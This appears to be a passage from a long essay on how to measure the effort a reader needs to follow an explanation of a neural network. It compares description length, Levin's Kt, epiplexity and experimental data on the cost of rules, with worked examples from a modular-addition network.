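Definitions can't shorten everything this well. Aksenov and colleagues prove that when the order of symbols matters, some strings can't be shortened by more than a constant factor, even with a fairly generous supply of names. Their model of MathLib instead resembles place notation, in which a few names (ten, hundred, thousand) shorten every large number. A trained network may be more like an arbitrary string than like arithmetic. If it has memorised thousands of unrelated facts, new definitions probably won't make its explanation much shorter.

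### A structural cost and an interpretive cost

When someone explains a network, part of the cost comes from how they divide it up and part from saying what the pieces mean. Gauderis and colleagues separate these. For a model M and a way I of interpreting its parts,

$$L(M, I) = L^{\mathrm{rep}}(M) + L^{\mathrm{int}}(M, I)$$

The first term is the structural cost, the number of bits needed to describe each part and how the parts are wired together. A computer can calculate it from the model once someone has chosen a code. The second is the interpretive cost of translating the parts into the reader's concepts. It grows with the "conceptual gap" between the parts and the reader's picture of the world.

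The sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest version of the explanation. Writing down the model and then the translation conveys the explanation, but there may be a shorter way to do it. Lowering the sum therefore lowers the bound, but may not change the length of the shortest version.

Their worked example is a classifier with 64 inputs that identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Each parameter takes 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram takes 16.

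| Decomposition | Wiring | Parameters | Structural cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box from inputs to outputs | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Three boxes, with a shared bottleneck feeding both animal and colour | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Three boxes, with the bottleneck feeding only animal | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

Extra wiring makes the diagram longer but reduces the parameters by more than it adds. The last step also separates the two jobs, so a reader can study the colour part without knowing anything about animals.

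A smaller structural cost is an improvement only if it doesn't cost too much in interpretation. Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion. Replacing M by a more compact M′ gives a more concise explanation, by their measure, exactly when

$$L^{\mathrm{rep}}(M) - L^{\mathrm{rep}}(M') \;\ge\; L^{\mathrm{int}}(M', I) - L^{\mathrm{int}}(M, I)$$

This restates the requirement that the total should not go up in terms of what someone would have to measure. Going from one box to three saves 272 bits, which is 34 characters of plain text at 8 bits each. That is enough for one label such as "fires for fur but not for feathers", but the bottleneck has four values that may need labels. If the labels add more than 272 bits, the one-box version has the lower total.

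Gauderis and colleagues give a condition, comonotonic coding, that allows us to minimise the structural cost and ignore the interpretive cost, which nobody has a good way to calculate. The condition holds if any decomposition that the code describes at least as briefly as another is also at least as easy for the reader to interpret. The right-hand side of the criterion is then never positive for a more compact model, so every compression meets the criterion.

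The proof is immediate because the condition assumes what one would want to know. The hard part is finding such a code. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code in their worked example isn't comonotonic, and that none of their formal results assume that a network's regularities match human concepts. They are hopeful because Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems, and because in practice compression often yields parts people can interpret. They also note that this could fail if a more compact decomposition replaces parts that closely match human concepts with parts that don't.

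Suppose one reader finds M easier to interpret than M′ and another finds M′ easier. A code must give either M or M′ the shorter description, or give both the same length, and any of these choices breaks the condition for at least one reader. No single code can therefore represent the interpretive effort of both readers, so the supposedly objective part of the measure depends on who the reader is.

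### Why formal simplicity can mislead

Endress argues that formal simplicity is generally unrelated to what people find easy, because ease depends on their mental primitives, the operations and representations their minds already have.

For example, people notice symmetry more readily than repetition, even though a symmetrical figure takes longer to describe. Repeating a shape side by side requires copying it and moving the copy, while making a symmetrical figure also requires flipping the copy.

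In other examples, the formal rule stays the same and only the material changes. Seven-month-old infants who hear syllables in the pattern ABB, such as "ledidi" and "wijeje", recognise the pattern in new syllables. Adults can learn such repetition patterns in vowels but have trouble learning them in consonants. They can also learn them over categories of meaning, such as animals and clothes, but fail to learn them over nouns and verbs, as in noun-noun-verb. The rule is equally complex in each case, so its complexity can't explain why some versions are harder to learn.

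Endress also objects to the usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity, that changing the language changes the complexity by at most a constant. In a language with both addition and multiplication built in, a program that adds and a program that multiplies can be equally short, but in a language with only addition, the program that multiplies is longer. The difference stays within the constant, yet the choice of language determines whether one task counts as harder than the other, which is what someone comparing explanations wants to know.

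He finds a stranger consequence in the compression model of word learning, one that makes it hard to believe anyone learns this way. If a learner hears "dog" over and over and then "pig" over and over, the units that minimise description length get longer as the recording does. The best unit is "dogdogdog" after one minute, four repetitions of "dog" after two minutes, and five after three.

These cases make a strong argument against scoring ease with an arbitrary formal language. They support the claim that simplicity and ease are "generally unrelated" less well, because Endress chose them as examples and did not sample tasks to see how often the two go together. Compressibility predicted recall quite well in the memory experiments with colours and sequences. But people could readily detect the repetitions and pairings in those experiments, so the results fit his view that the code has to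 resemble the one the reader uses.

Familiar concepts may also explain why people sometimes prefer a longer explanation. Endress describes an experiment by Pacer and Lombrozo about a patient who has lost weight and is tired. One explanation is reduced appetite and insomnia. Another adds that depression caused both. People preferred the second, even though it has three causes instead of two. Endress suggests that depression lets them group the other causes and the symptoms into one chunk. That would work only for someone who already has the concept of depression. The experiment measured preference, so it doesn't show that the longer explanation was easier to follow.

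Endress proposes finding out which primitives people have before calculating complexity. He notes that researchers could infer them from what people find difficult. This is circular in the same way as counting chunks, unless researchers infer the primitives from one set of tasks and use them to predict performance on another.

### Whose library?

A specialist and a newcomer can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Written out three times, the 20-symbol phrase from the earlier example counts as 60 symbols for either reader. Using a name instead counts as 6 for a specialist, who already knows the term and can skip the definition, but 91 for a newcomer, including the effort of learning it. The specialist should therefore prefer the name, and the newcomer the phrase.

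Averaging over readers hides the extra burden on newcomers. In a team of seven specialists and three newcomers, the version with the name needs an average of 31.5 symbols per reader, a little over half as many as the phrase, but each newcomer still needs 31 more symbols with the name than with the phrase.

One reason to use the specialist's library is that specialists read most explanations of networks and can spread the effort of learning a term over years of work. But they also keep adding to the library to suit their own habits. Endress suggests that experts prefer theories they can process fluently and pass these on to their students, even if the theories remain unintelligible to everyone else. If a measure used only the specialist's library, a field could improve its scores by training its members in its own jargon, which would not help an outsider asked to check an explanation.

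The reader can also be a machine. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that Lean's libraries contain many definitions and proofs that people find trivial but that must be spelled out for the computer. But a superhuman AI mathematician might need only two pages on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. So a library taken from a machine's proofs would be a bad substitute for a human one.

It seems best to choose the library of abstractions to suit the people who will use the explanation, and to publish that library with the score. A list of school and university topics would be enough, with a short test to confirm that readers know them. The scorer has to fix the list beforehand, since an author who can add to it freely can hide difficult material there. For a mixed audience, two scores, one for each group of readers, are more useful than an average. A large gap between them means much of the explanation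 depends on training that only some readers have.

### Concepts nobody has

A network may also use a concept that no reader already knows. A specialist's only advantage is then being able to learn it faster.

Sometimes the concept needed to explain a network already exists in another field. Researchers first described networks that perform multiplication using a library of concepts that lacked discrete logarithms, so the networks' method looked complicated. Number theorists had known about discrete logarithms for centuries, and using them made the description simpler. A long description is therefore weak evidence that a concept is alien to humans, since nobody can search every library of concepts people have built.

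If no such concept turns up, one option is to use the nearest familiar one, as with the "legal language" label. This keeps the explanation short but makes it less faithful. Adding exceptions can restore faithfulness but lengthens the definition, which may end up as long as the part it describes if many are needed. The bottleneck in the classifier of Gauderis and colleagues has 128 parameters, or 1,024 bits. Listing them all would describe the bottleneck completely, but the reader would learn nothing about what it is for.

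The other option is to teach the concept, for instance by showing people many inputs that activate the feature and many that don't, then testing them on new ones. People learn some categories this way without being able to define them, such as the look of a particular painter's work. The definition then consists of examples, so both d and the learning cost are likely to be large. Under the break-even rule, teaching is worthwhile if the concept is used often enough for the symbols saved to exceed d plus the learning cost. With d = 5,000, a learning cost of 4,000 and 18 symbols saved per use, that takes 501 uses. A feature that appears throughout a network, or in many networks, could be used that often. If a feature matters in only one circuit, most readers would be better off with the rough label and a warning about where it fails.

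## Whether the costs combine into one well-defined measure

A specialist and a newcomer can disagree about which of two explanations is easier, and each can be right about their own effort. A sceptic could go further and argue that no explanation has a single effort cost:

1. Effort depends on the reader.
2. It depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation.
3. It depends on the order and layout of the explanation.
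4. Adding different costs together requires exchange rates, such as how many extra steps are as bad as one more item in working memory.
5. Nothing in the explanation fixes the reader, the task, the presentation or the exchange rates.
6. So an explanation has no single effort cost.

### How strong the premises are

Few writers on explanation deny that effort depends on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations "theory-laden" because the best one depends on the concepts a person starts with and the kinds of explanation they find easy. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for methods of explaining AI, defines interpretability as the extent to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something. It presents this as a working definition rather than a measurement scale. But there are limits to how much readers differ. Weights from earlier studies predicted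 the response times of Bettman's participants almost as well as weights fitted to those participants.

The task matters too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants to make crude changes to a network may accept a coarser explanation than someone who wants guarantees about its performance. Even a single task leaves open how good the answer has to be. Gabaix and Graeber (2024), in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, therefore define complexity as a curve. It gives the mental effort L needed to reach performance q, where 0 is what a person achieves without thinking and 1 is a perfect choice. In their main example the curve is

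$$L(q) = C\,q^{1/(1-a)}$$

With C = 100 and a = 3/4, solving a problem perfectly takes 100 units of effort, while solving it 70% of the way takes 24. If every problem has the same a, C alone ranks them. Otherwise their effort curves can cross. A problem with C = 60 and a = 1/2 takes less effort than the first to solve perfectly (60 units) but more to solve 70% of the way (29 units). Gabaix and Graeber get a single number for each problem only by assuming a shape for the curve.

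Presentation is the easiest to deal with. A scorer can count two layouts of the same content as two explanations, or score the content by its best order. For the sum of eight numbers in the pebble game, the best order has a peak load of five, and this minimum depends only on the sum. But readers may not find the best order on their own.

Converting the different kinds of effort into one unit is harder. Seconds are a reasonable common unit for reading, adding and multiplying, since Bettman's team could estimate how long each takes. But none of the experiments on program tracing or on relating variables shows how many steps are equivalent to holding one more item in memory, and there may be no constant rate. Going from two items to three probably adds little effort, while going from six to seven may make a reader lose track and start again.

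Nothing in the explanation fixes these four things, so the premise is true. But it shows only that effort depends on several variables, which doesn't make effort undefined.

### The comparison with fuel consumption

An explanation can have a well-defined effort cost relative to a stated reader, task, presentation and set of exchange rates. Fuel consumption is measured in a similar way. The fuel a car burns per 100 kilometres depends on the driver, the speed, the load and the road as well as the car, so testers put the car on rollers and drive it through a prescribed schedule of speeds. This gives a well-defined result, and anyone with the equipment can repeat the test.

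*Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models* (2025) formally defines a model's complexity, but only relative to a specified observer. Complexity here means the stress the observer perceives in dealing with the model. Each observer can also specify which types of function count as interpretable. That makes the definition precise, but precision guarantees little, because an observer could declare anything simple.

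A test is useful only if its conditions resemble the ones people care about and small changes in them don't reverse most of its rankings. A hybrid car may burn less fuel than a diesel in town but more on the motorway, so a buyer needs both figures.

The strongest part of the sceptic's case is that the comparison with cars fails when different costs must be weighted against each other. Fuel is a single quantity, so once testers have fixed the driving conditions, they have nothing left to choose. Someone who has fixed the reader, task and presentation of an explanation still has to combine the number of chunks, the peak load, the number of steps and the list of missing concepts. This is more like combining a car's fuel consumption, noise and boot space into one figure.

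Gabaix and Graeber ask people which of two tasks was harder, and turn the answers into scores by using two mental sums, 7 + 53 and 7 + 53 + 394 + 7893, as fixed points. Other fixed points would change the scores but not the order of the tasks, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day was warmest. The arbitrary choice of fixed points is therefore harmless, whereas the choice of exchange rates between costs can change the order.

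### Why the invariance theorem doesn't help

The invariance theorem limits the effect of changing the programming language to a constant. Something similar holds for changing the reader when the cost of an explanation is its length. A newcomer can learn everything a specialist knows and then read the specialist's version, so the newcomer's explanation needs to be longer by at most the length of that training, however long the specialist's version is.

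But the training may take years, while the explanation takes ten minutes. In the earlier example of replacing a phrase with a name, learning the name took a newcomer 85 symbols, 14 times the specialist's total. A constant this large stops mattering only when explanations are much longer than the training, and few people would read an explanation that long.

The theorem also covers only length. A computer that runs another machine's programs through an interpreter usually takes several steps for each original step, so the gap in running time grows with the length of the run. Someone who works out 565 cosines by hand, instead of reading them from a table, does the extra work 565 times. Working memory is a more serious obstacle, since a reader who can hold three items has to write things down to imitate one who can hold seven.

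### Adding the logarithm of time

Computer scientists have several ways to include running time in Kolmogorov complexity. The simplest is to fix a time limit and look for the shortest program that prints the string within it. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, contrast this with a measure by Leonid Levin, called Kt, which considers length and time together:

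$$\mathrm{Kt}(x) = \min_{p,\,t}\ \bigl\{\,|p| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil \;:\; p \text{ outputs } x \text{ in } t \text{ steps}\,\bigr\}$$

Here |p| is the program's length in bits. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues explain in *Frontier Search* that a program m bits shorter can take 2ᵐ times as long and still get the same score.

That rate gives far too little weight to a person's time. The 565 cosines add log₂ 565 ≈ 9.1 bits, barely more than one typed character. All 2,938 steps of the cosine calculation add 11.5 bits, and the three steps of looking up an answer in the table add 1.6. An explanation that was 11 bits shorter would therefore be preferred even if it turned a few seconds of work into more than an hour.

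The logarithm in Kt has a justification from a different task, which is finding a program that nobody has written yet. In *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity*, Fortnow describes Levin's procedure for this search, which runs all programs side by side and gives each program p a fraction 2^(−|p|) of the time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about t × 2^|p| steps in total. The logarithm of this is |p| + log₂ t, so Kt measures how long the search takes. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives the corresponding guarantee for solving problems. A universal solver needs at most 2^ℓ times as long as the best solver for the task, where ℓ is the best solver's length, and this factor can be astronomically large.

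Someone given a finished explanation reads the text once and then carries out the steps, so adding the two costs is more natural than multiplying them. The reader doesn't have to search for the explanation, so the work doesn't double with every extra bit. Fortnow mentions a variant by Eric Allender that adds the whole running time instead of its logarithm. In that variant, the program only has to produce whichever bit of the string someone asks for, which is closer to a simulation task than printing the whole string.

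Many other rates are possible. Sun and colleagues suggest weighting speed more heavily if people will run the program often, and length more heavily if the aim is to estimate Kolmogorov complexity. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) treats Kolmogorov's and Levin's measures as two points on a continuum of ways to combine length with the logarithm of running time, and notes that the same mathematics works for the maximum memory a program uses. This mathematics does not determine the right rate for a human reader.

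### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Gauderis and colleagues suggest that a measure called epiplexity might be better suited to observers with limited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define it using the two-part code with a time limit. The hypotheses are programs that each describe a probability distribution over strings of n bits. Within T(n) steps, such a program must be able to draw a random string from its distribution, and it must also be able to calculate the probability of any string it receives. For a random source of data X, the best program is

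$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\ \bigl\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\bigr\}$$

The length of this program, |P\*|, is the epiplexity of X. It measures the structure an observer with this much time can find. The other term, the expected value of log₂ 1/P\*(X), is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the observer.

A pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. It stretches a short random seed, say 256 bits, into a much longer string, say a million bits, that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one noticeably better than chance. (Cryptographers rely on such generators, although nobody has proved that they exist.) An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so by the standard definition the output contains only 256 bits of information. Kt is also small, because a short program containing the right seed can print the string quickly. But to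 an observer with limited time and no seed, the output looks like a million random bits.

Finzi and colleagues prove that their measures reflect this. For observers limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n),

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon < \text{time-bounded entropy} \le n + c, \qquad \text{epiplexity} \le c + n\varepsilon$$

where c is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage over chance that an efficient test can achieve. Nearly all of the string counts as random, and almost none of it as structure.

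The generator itself is short and can draw strings quickly by choosing a seed at random. It isn't the best program because calculating the probability of a given string would require trying 2²⁵⁶ seeds to see which ones produce it.

An explanation can help a reader as the seed helps this observer. Once the observer has the seed and the generator, the string's time-bounded entropy drops from about a million bits to about zero. Finzi and colleagues also define conditional versions of both measures, for an observer who already has some information. A scorer could use these to represent a reader's library.

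The measures also support the premise about presentation. With unlimited computing power, two pieces of data contain the same total information in either order. Finzi's team trained language models on chess games and found that, with enough computing power, time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both higher when the final position came before the moves. The games were harder to predict in this order, but the models could learn more structure from them.

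Epiplexity is still far from a measure of human effort. It limits computation but doesn't model chunks or human working memory. Finzi and colleagues say one could also restrict the programs' memory, but they focus on time. Running time within the limit doesn't affect the score, so a program that finishes immediately scores no better than an equally long one that uses every permitted step. A polynomial limit such as n³ is also much too generous for people, since it allows 1.4 million steps when n is 113.

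In practice, the team estimates epiplexity by training neural networks, so the observer is a network, not a person. They also look for data with high epiplexity, because models can learn more from it. Someone scoring explanations wants to know how little effort a reader needs, and an explanation with a lot of learnable structure could still be exhausting to follow.

### Five ways to predict the same answer

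The network that adds modulo 113 shows how much depends on the exchange rate. The table compares five ways to predict its answer for one pair of numbers. The lengths are rough. They assume 8 bits per character, except for the entries in the answer table.

| Account | Length (bits) | Peak load (items) | Steps for one answer | What the reader must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | 87,000 | 3 | 3 | How to read a table |
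| Add and wrap round | 300 | 3 | 2.5 on average | Whole-number arithmetic |
| Cosine formula, candidate by candidate | 400 | 7 | 2,938 | Remainders and cosines |
| Cosine formula, frequency by frequency | 400 | More than 113 | 2,938 | Remainders and cosines |
| Signs of the cosines only | 400 | 4 | At most 759 | Remainders, and when a cosine is negative |

The last row uses the earlier shortcut of dropping candidates with a negative cosine at any of the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, but the reader tests one candidate at a time. The reader only has to remember a + b, the current candidate, the place in the list of frequencies and the latest remainder. The first candidate that passes all five tests is the answer.

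The columns aren't independent. The full formula needs a printed table of cosines, which the length above leaves out. Including 113 cosines at 16 bits each would add 1,808 bits and make the explanation more than five times as long. The scorer has to count the table as either knowledge or text.

If the reader only wants the answers, "Add and wrap round" ranks first under any sensible exchange rate, because it is at least as good as every other account in every column. The order of the others is less certain. If each bit of length counts as one point, for example, their order may depend on whether each step counts as one point or 200.

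| Account | Score at 1 point per step | Score at 200 points per step |
|---|---|---|
| Add and wrap round | 303 | 800 |
| Signs of the cosines only | 1,159 | 152,200 |
| Cosine formula | 3,338 | 588,000 |
| Table of answers | 87,003 | 87,600 |

The table of answers moves from last place to second. Both rates are defensible. A reader who must memorise the explanation should count length heavily, since memorising 12,769 entries would take far longer than doing a few thousand calculations. With the explanation on paper, a reader looks up only one entry of the table and should care mainly about steps. The table overtakes the full formula at about 30 points per step and overtakes the version with signs at about 115.

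Like the rate, the number of predictions can change which explanation is easier to use. At one point per step, with length counted only once, a reader who makes 30 predictions should prefer the table to the full formula. So we can't say how easy an explanation is to use without specifying how often the reader will use it.

More detailed explanations of a network can take far more steps to follow. The network that Yip and colleagues explained as numerical integration adds modulo 59 and has 512 neurons, so a reader who adds up every rectangle for every candidate must add 30,208 rectangles to get one answer. Using the integrals instead reduces this to one cosine per frequency and candidate, but the small error this introduces makes the explanation less faithful to the network. A score that didn't include this error would reflect only the reduction in steps.

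### Weighted sums, separate costs and ceilings

The main attraction of a weighted sum is that it ranks every pair of explanations. This is necessary for an automated search, which must check whether each change is an improvement. The results of Bettman's team also support using a weighted sum within the step count.

Adding peak load to the same sum is much harder to justify, because a sum lets a large enough reduction in one cost offset any increase in another. If an explanation requires a reader to hold 113 totals in mind, removing a thousand steps won't make it usable without paper.

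Even costs of the same kind may not combine by simple addition. Gabaix and Graeber combine the complexities of a problem's parts using a formula that depends on how much each part matters to the decision. Suppose there are two parts, each with complexity 100, and a = 3/4 again. If both matter equally, the total is 200, the same as an ordinary sum. If one part accounts for 90% of the variation in the best choice, the total is only about 130, because people can put most of their effort into that part.

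Reporting the costs separately avoids the need for exchange rates between them. One explanation is then better than another if it is no worse on any cost and better on at least one. This rule is enough to prefer "add and wrap round" to the other four accounts, and to prefer working through the cosine formula by candidate rather than by frequency. It can't rank the table against the formula, which is arguably correct, since the better choice depends on the reader's purpose. However, the rule leaves many comparisons unsettled. If four costs were unrelated to one another, one of two explanations would be better on all four only one time in eight.

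A third option is to set a ceiling on each cost and choose the shortest explanation that stays below all of them. This avoids having to decide how many steps an item in memory is worth. It extends the approach of Gauderis and colleagues, in which the user first sets a threshold for faithfulness. The time limit in epiplexity and the bounds of the cognitive window that Ai and colleagues propose are also ceilings. With ceilings of four items and 1,000 steps, the table, the short rule and the version with signs all qualify, but the full cosine formula does not, in either order.

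Someone has to choose the ceilings, and the memory experiments don't provide a sharp one. Improvements below a ceiling also don't count. One remedy is to repeat the comparison at several ceilings and plot the length of the shortest allowed explanation at each. Raising a ceiling can only allow more explanations, so this length either falls or stays the same. The curve shows how much shorter an explanation can get if the reader is willing to work harder.

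For explanations of networks, a mixed approach seems most defensible. A scorer could weight each kind of step by how long it takes, limit peak load and assumed knowledge to suit the intended readers, and report length separately. Automated searches could then minimise length or time within those limits.

There may be no faithful explanation of a large network that fits within four items, a thousand steps and school mathematics. Ceilings would make this clear by ruling out every faithful explanation, whereas a weighted sum would still rank one best, even if no person could follow it.

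## Whether the measure can be taken from real readers

The natural way to set the weights and ceilings in an effort measure is to collect data from people using explanations. A researcher can record readers' eye and brain activity, how long they take, how many mistakes they make, how hard they say the task was, and how much money they would give up to avoid repeating it.

These records often conflict. In the alien experiments, harder explanations slowed people down but hardly affected their accuracy, and the effort ratings of Bettman's participants correlated only weakly with their response times. Each record also has a weakness. Someone who gives up after ten seconds looks fast, mistakes are a poor measure of effort when a task is easy, and people lose nothing by rating a task carelessly.

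Physiological signals don't depend on the reader's opinion. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) explains that a brain scanner measures blood oxygen, which shows which regions are active while someone works through a program. *CogAdapt* (2026) lists studies that combine scanning or electroencephalography (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity) with eye tracking. Such combinations could help with circuit diagrams, because a rise in mental workload when a reader looks at a particular arrow might show where the reader is struggling. But scanner time is expensive, and nobody has a formula that turns brain activity into an amount of effort.

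### What people pay to avoid a rule

Asking people to give up money makes careless answers costly. Oprea used this method in *What Makes a Rule Complex?* to put prices on the features of a rule. He described each rule as a finite automaton, a simple model of a procedure made up of states and transitions. Each state has an instruction for what to do, and each transition moves the procedure from one state to another when a particular event occurs. The rule "type x until you see b, then type y forever" has two states. The second is absorbing, meaning that the procedure never leaves it, so the person can stop watching for b once they reach it.

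The participants were 275 people, mostly undergraduates in California. Each followed 14 rules, typing 20 letters per rule, and the computer showed a random letter after each choice. They then named the least they would accept to follow each rule again instead of typing the same letter repeatedly for $2. The computer drew a payment between $2 and $6 and assigned the rule only if the payment was at least the amount the person had named, so people did best by answering honestly. Someone who named $2.90 put the rule's cost at $0.90.

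The table shows some of the averages.

| Rule | States | Cost | Time (seconds) | People who made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type x until b, then y forever | 2 | $0.69 | 15 | 1% |
| Type x until b, then y until a, and start over | 2 | $1.00 | 57 | 8% |
| The same rule, with two rounds written out | 4 | $1.79 | 73 | 9% |
| Type x until b has come up three times, then y until a, and start over | 4 | $1.23 | 49 | 7% |
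| Type x until a, y until b, x until b, y until a, and start over | 4 | $1.73 | 74 | 16% |

Across all the rules, an extra state added $0.24 to the cost and about nine seconds to the time. An extra transition added $0.12 and had no clear effect on time. Oprea counted only transitions in excess of the number of states, because every new state needs at least one. An absorbing state lowered the cost by $0.20 and saved 44 seconds.

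The second and third rules in the table always produce the same letters. People could have saved effort by noticing this, but they still wanted $0.79 more to follow the longer rule. The scorer has to assess the explanation as written, because a measure based on the shortest equivalent description would give both rules the same score and miss a difference that matters to readers.

For counting rules, the automaton measure errs in the opposite direction and overstates the cost. The last two rules in the table have equally many states and transitions as automata, but people put the cost of the counting rule $0.50 lower, about what the estimates predict for removing two states. They evidently kept a count in their heads instead of treating "one b so far" and "two b's so far" as separate situations. Similarly, an automaton needs 113 states to add up a stream of numbers modulo 113, which comes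 to about $27 at $0.24 per state, but a person needs only a running total. Following many different instructions seems to take people the most effort, and remembering a number takes much less.

In one variation of the task, hiding all but the latest letter made no significant difference to the cost. In another, people saw all 20 letters at once and had to work out in their heads what the last choice should be, which raised the cost by $0.30 and the time by 17 seconds. This second version is the closest to a simulation task, so prices from the ordinary version are probably too low for readers who have to predict an output without writing down the steps. However, only 54 people did it, and the estimate is rough.

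The prices also come from very small rules. The third state added $0.29 and the fourth only $0.18, which suggests each new state adds less than the one before. Nobody could report a cost above $4, because the offers stopped at $6. When Oprea extends his estimates to the rule for picking the best of 40 options, the cost reaches nearly $80, far more than most people would pay to avoid comparing 40 things. An explanation of a network can easily have 40 parts, so these prices can't be applied to it.

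### Cost, time and mistakes

On average, the features that made people pay more to avoid a rule also made the rule slower to use, except for transitions. But a person's average time was barely correlated (0.08) with the average amount they paid to avoid the rules. Oprea suggests that people may dislike learning the structure of a rule, which takes the same effort however long they then spend using it.

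Mistakes followed a different pattern. Two rules with the same number of states and transitions both cost $1.00, but people made mistakes on 8% of attempts at one and 17% at the other. A rule that required people to wait for an irregular series of letters cost less than the last rule in the table ($1.60 against $1.73) but led to nearly twice as many mistakes (29% against 16%). Part of the reason is that under some rules, a person who misreads a letter may still type the right one next. People didn't seem to take this into account when they named their prices, even though they had already tried every rule.

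So we shouldn't expect weights that predict one of these outcomes to predict the others. Someone checking a network for safety should mainly care about readers' mistakes. If the goal is to get busy engineers to read explanations at all, the more relevant measure is how much they would pay to avoid reading them.

Practice lowered both time and cost, but much of the benefit depended on keeping the same letters in the rule. After doing one of the two costliest rules ten times, people needed a third less time. Among those who had made almost no mistakes from the start, the cost fell by $0.48, equal to the cost of two states. When Oprea replaced the letters and left everything else unchanged, about half of the reduction in cost remained, but nearly all the gain in speed disappeared. This suggests that a definition in an explanation helps mainly if authors keep using the same name. A reader who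 has mastered a circuit with parts called G1 to G7 may be almost as slow as a beginner on an identical circuit with other labels.

### How much readers differ

Costs varied about as much between people as between rules. The standard deviation of people's average costs was $0.91, and the gap between the cheapest and most expensive rules was $1.10. Ability explains part of the variation between people. Going from the lowest possible score to the highest on a short set of reasoning and working memory tests was associated with a $1.80 lower cost, equivalent to more than seven states. Some of the variation is probably due to inattention, since 17% of participants named the same price for every rule and most of them never moved the slider.

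Among the others, the effects were fairly consistent in direction. An extra state raised the cost for 87% of them, and an extra transition did so for 69%. The size of the effects varied much more, and the number of states accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in cost that remained after allowing for the other features and each person's average. An effort measure fitted to data like these could often predict which of two explanations most readers will find harder, but it would be much worse at predicting how hard a particular reader will find either one.

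### When readers switch to a simpler rule

A reader who finds an explanation laborious may also abandon it for something easier. Banovetz and Oprea (2022), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, studied this with a game in which people repeatedly chose between two options. Whichever option a person tried first always paid 65 points. The other was equally likely to pay 0, 65 or 100 points, and it kept paying the same amount for the rest of the round. The best strategy is to try the other option immediately and go back only if it pays nothing.

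This strategy takes four states, because the player must remember which option came first and whether the other turned out to be worthless. A player who starts every round with the same option needs only three. Never trying the other option takes one or two states, and choosing at random takes one, but these strategies earn less.

Of 60 people who had to keep track of everything themselves, 35% used the best strategy and 42% chose more or less at random. When the screen showed another 60 people what each option had paid, 72% used the best strategy and 3% chose more or less at random.

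Slips alone would not produce this pattern. Among people who understood the instructions well and played the best strategy, 75% of the first group used one fewer state by always starting with the same option, compared with 21% of the second group. Adding a distracting memory task nearly doubled decision times but barely changed the mix of strategies. The display might also have helped people discover the best strategy, so Banovetz and Oprea gave it to another group and removed it halfway through. After that, 38% moved to a simpler strategy, compared with 7% of those who kept the display.

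This display may have helped so much because it gave people the result they needed. In the earlier experiment, where hiding the past made no difference, the display was a log of letters, and people still had to work out from it where they were in the rule. If that is the reason, notes help readers most when they record the current position in a calculation, such as the best candidate so far, and a complete record of the steps may help very little.

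Switching also affects how researchers should interpret errors in a simulation task. A reader who applies "add and wrap round" but leaves out the wrapping will be wrong on the 6,328 pairs that need it and right on all the others. A reader who makes careless slips would get some pairs of both kinds wrong. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish the two, although only the careless reader is using the explanation.

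### Fourteen measures of complexity

In the experiments so far, people received a rule or a set of instructions. Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, tested how well people discover a rule from examples, which is also how a reader would have to learn a network feature that has no familiar name. Participants saw twelve inputs, each a or b, and the output, x or y, that followed each one. They then predicted the outputs for twelve more inputs, and succeeded if they got at least eleven right. In the main experiment, 99 people tried eight rules and succeeded 41% of the time. The easiest rule alternated between x and y, and 76% found it, while only 5% found the hardest.

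The researchers compared these results with 14 measures of complexity.

| Measure | What it captures | How well it predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Partition complexity | How many patterns a person must tell apart to predict the output | Among the two best, with a correlation of about 2/3 or more |
| Sparsity complexity | How many earlier inputs and outputs a person must attend to | Among the two best, with a correlation of about 2/3 or more |
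| Transitions | Arrows in the automaton | Moderately |
| Machine complexity | Logic gates needed to build the rule in hardware | Moderately |
| States | States in the automaton | Poorly |
| Entropy and approximations to Kolmogorov complexity (six measures) | How irregular the strings of inputs or outputs are | Poorly, with correlations well below 0.5 |
| Mutual information | How much the inputs reveal about the output, statistically | Worst of all |

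The other two measures, which count how often changing an input would change the output, fell somewhere in between.

Two of the rules illustrate why the top measures did well. The first rule gives each input letter its own output. In the second rule, one letter keeps the previous output and the other flips it. Both rules have two states and the same number of transitions, but the first requires a person to tell apart only two patterns, while the second requires four because its output depends on the previous output as well as the input. The success rate was 64% for the first rule and 22% for the second.

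The number of states mattered much less for finding a rule than for carrying one out. People found 49% of the two-state rules and 32% of the three-state ones, but the rates differed by up to 68 percentage points among rules with the same number of states. An explanation that is easy to follow may therefore describe something readers would have struggled to find themselves, and a measure that suits one task may not suit the other.

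The approximations of Kolmogorov complexity describe the strings people saw, not the rule, so their poor performance is not good evidence against description length. The shortest program that turns the inputs into the outputs would be a closer counterpart to the length of an explanation. Kendall and Oprea mention this measure but know of no way to approximate it. The ranking also rests on only eight rules, so another eight might produce a different order in the middle of the table.

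They also argue that the rules have a common order of difficulty, so that people who find a hard one tend to find the easier ones too. As evidence, they calculate the average success over all eight rules of the people who found each rule, and report a correlation of 0.97 between this average and the rule's difficulty. But the average includes the rule used to select these people, which raises the average more for hard rules. Even if success on one rule were unrelated to success on any other, people who found the hardest rule would average about 53% and people who found the easiest about 44%. The correlation would still be close to 1, so the reported 0.97 doesn't establish a common order.

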